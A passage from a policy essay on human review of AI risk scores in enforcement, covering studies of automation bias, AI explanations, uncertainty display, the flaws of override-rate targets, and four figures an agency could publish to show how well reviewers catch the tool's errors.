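|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual grounds | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject as a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. Adding reasons made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on subjective grounds, such as low quality. It is easier for a reviewer to check whether a project has a prototype than to refute a fluent argument that the project is not good enough. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

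The researchers' account of the effect on quality has changed between versions of the study. In the first version, people who saw only the recommendation chose better entries than the other two groups, as judged by outside experts. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a further revision in which only the bare recommendation improved decisions. In every version, people who also saw reasons chose no better than those who saw the recommendation alone.

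The experiment did not involve enforcement, and its benchmark, outside experts' opinions of a health project, is less certain than a confirmed breach. Other studies have found weaker effects. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), AI-written analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance when they predicted incomes or reoffending. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the AI's estimated chance of being right. But the differences between the experiment's four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

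In an experiment described in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), people acting as lending officers often chose not to see why an AI considered one borrower riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed bias by race or gender. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on loans being repaid. An auditor with a revenue target might have a similar reason to skip the explanation for a risk score.

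Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews earlier studies and concludes that explanations seem to make it harder for people to spot an algorithm's mistakes. That may be too broad, because some explanations are easier to check than others. For example, "Claimed 60 hours of childcare; invoice shows 40" points the reviewer to a document, unlike a paragraph about a "pattern consistent with fraud." An agency should prefer explanations that can be checked against a document and test whether they help reviewers catch planted errors.

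### Showing how uncertain a score is

A score of 80 looks precise even if an equally good model would have given the same firm a 60. Showing reviewers this uncertainty might encourage them to look more closely at doubtful cases. In *Engaging with AI*, people who saw how confident the AI was became better at following its advice when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong. Zerilli and colleagues also mention simulated trials in which warnings about a tool's low accuracy may have reduced automation bias among judges. Both approaches require the reported confidence and accuracy figures to be correct.

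*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in admissions at a selective American university. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, which gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

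The experiment tested whether an applicant's chances depended on which model the university happened to use. Despite the paper's title, officers saw a single score with no measure of uncertainty, and they did not know which model had produced it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether displaying uncertainty helps.

Where the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score had no detectable effect on admission. It raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be random (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues rule out an effect larger than about one point, but the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so one point would still have meant about a quarter more admissions. Many of the score differences were also small, so the officers may have ignored the scores or may have used them but disregarded minor differences.

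This experiment did not involve enforcement either. Admissions officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to focus their attention. A reviewer who has to accept or reject a flag might respond differently. But a regulator could copy the design by building two equally accurate models and randomly choosing which one's output reviewers see for each firm. If approvals depended heavily on that choice, the agency would know that reviewers were deferring to the score, and it would have learned this without showing anyone a score it knew to be worse.

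### Why a target override rate would fail

A manager who tries to prevent rubber-stamping by telling staff to reject at least 10% of flags may make decisions worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers meet the target by rejecting 100 at random. On average, they remove 10 wrong flags and discard 90 sound ones, so wrong decisions rise from 100 to 180, even though the override rate equals the tool's error rate.

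Staff who had to meet a minimum override rate would probably not choose at random which flags to reject. They might reject the ones that would create the most work or bring the angriest complaints, which could spare large companies with good lawyers. A maximum override rate would be no better, because reviewers who had reached it would have to accept any further errors they found.

A single rate is a poor target because it combines two opposite mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Reviewers can make both mistakes in the same week and still meet their target.

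Zerilli and colleagues propose a stricter solution for tasks that a machine performs much better than people: barring staff from changing its output. This would prevent harmful overrides, but they also warn that officials who defer to an algorithm without thinking may be giving up their discretion unlawfully. They would therefore divide the work. For example, a computer could compare thousands of invoices with tax returns, while an official decided whether a discrepancy justified a penalty.

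### Four figures to publish

An agency could publish four figures each year instead of a single override rate. The table gives invented results.

| Figure | Example | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides by outcome | Breaches at 12 of 30 firms inspected after reviewers rejected their flags | Inspecting only the rejections that look doubtful |
| Planted errors caught | 15 of 50 | Planting errors that are too obvious |
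| Time per case | 40% of decisions took under two minutes | Leaving a file open without reading it |
| Breaches found at random | 2 of 50 unflagged firms | Combining years in which the tool changed |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes corrective overrides, which reject wrong advice, from detrimental ones, which reject correct advice. The first figure separates the two. In the example, 18 of the 30 overrides avoided a fruitless inspection and 12 would have missed a breach. Some of those 12 may still have been reasonable if nothing in the file pointed to the breach.

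The agency should publish the spread of review times per case as well as the average. If reviewers spend one minute on half of the files and 23 minutes on the rest, the average is 12 minutes, which looks adequate even though they may have read only half of the files.

Staff would find it harder to manipulate all four figures than any one of them. Reviewers who rejected more flags to catch planted errors would probably also discard more sound ones, which the follow-up inspections would reveal. Leaving files open longer would improve the recorded times but not the number of errors caught. The agency should publish the counts behind each percentage, because 30% of 10 planted errors is much weaker evidence than 30% of 200.

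The agency could collect the first set of figures before adopting the tool. Ugale argues that pilots and audits of anti-fraud tools should examine how people use the scores as well as whether the model is accurate. If reviewers in a pilot catch few planted errors, the agency can change their screen, workload or information before their decisions affect anyone.
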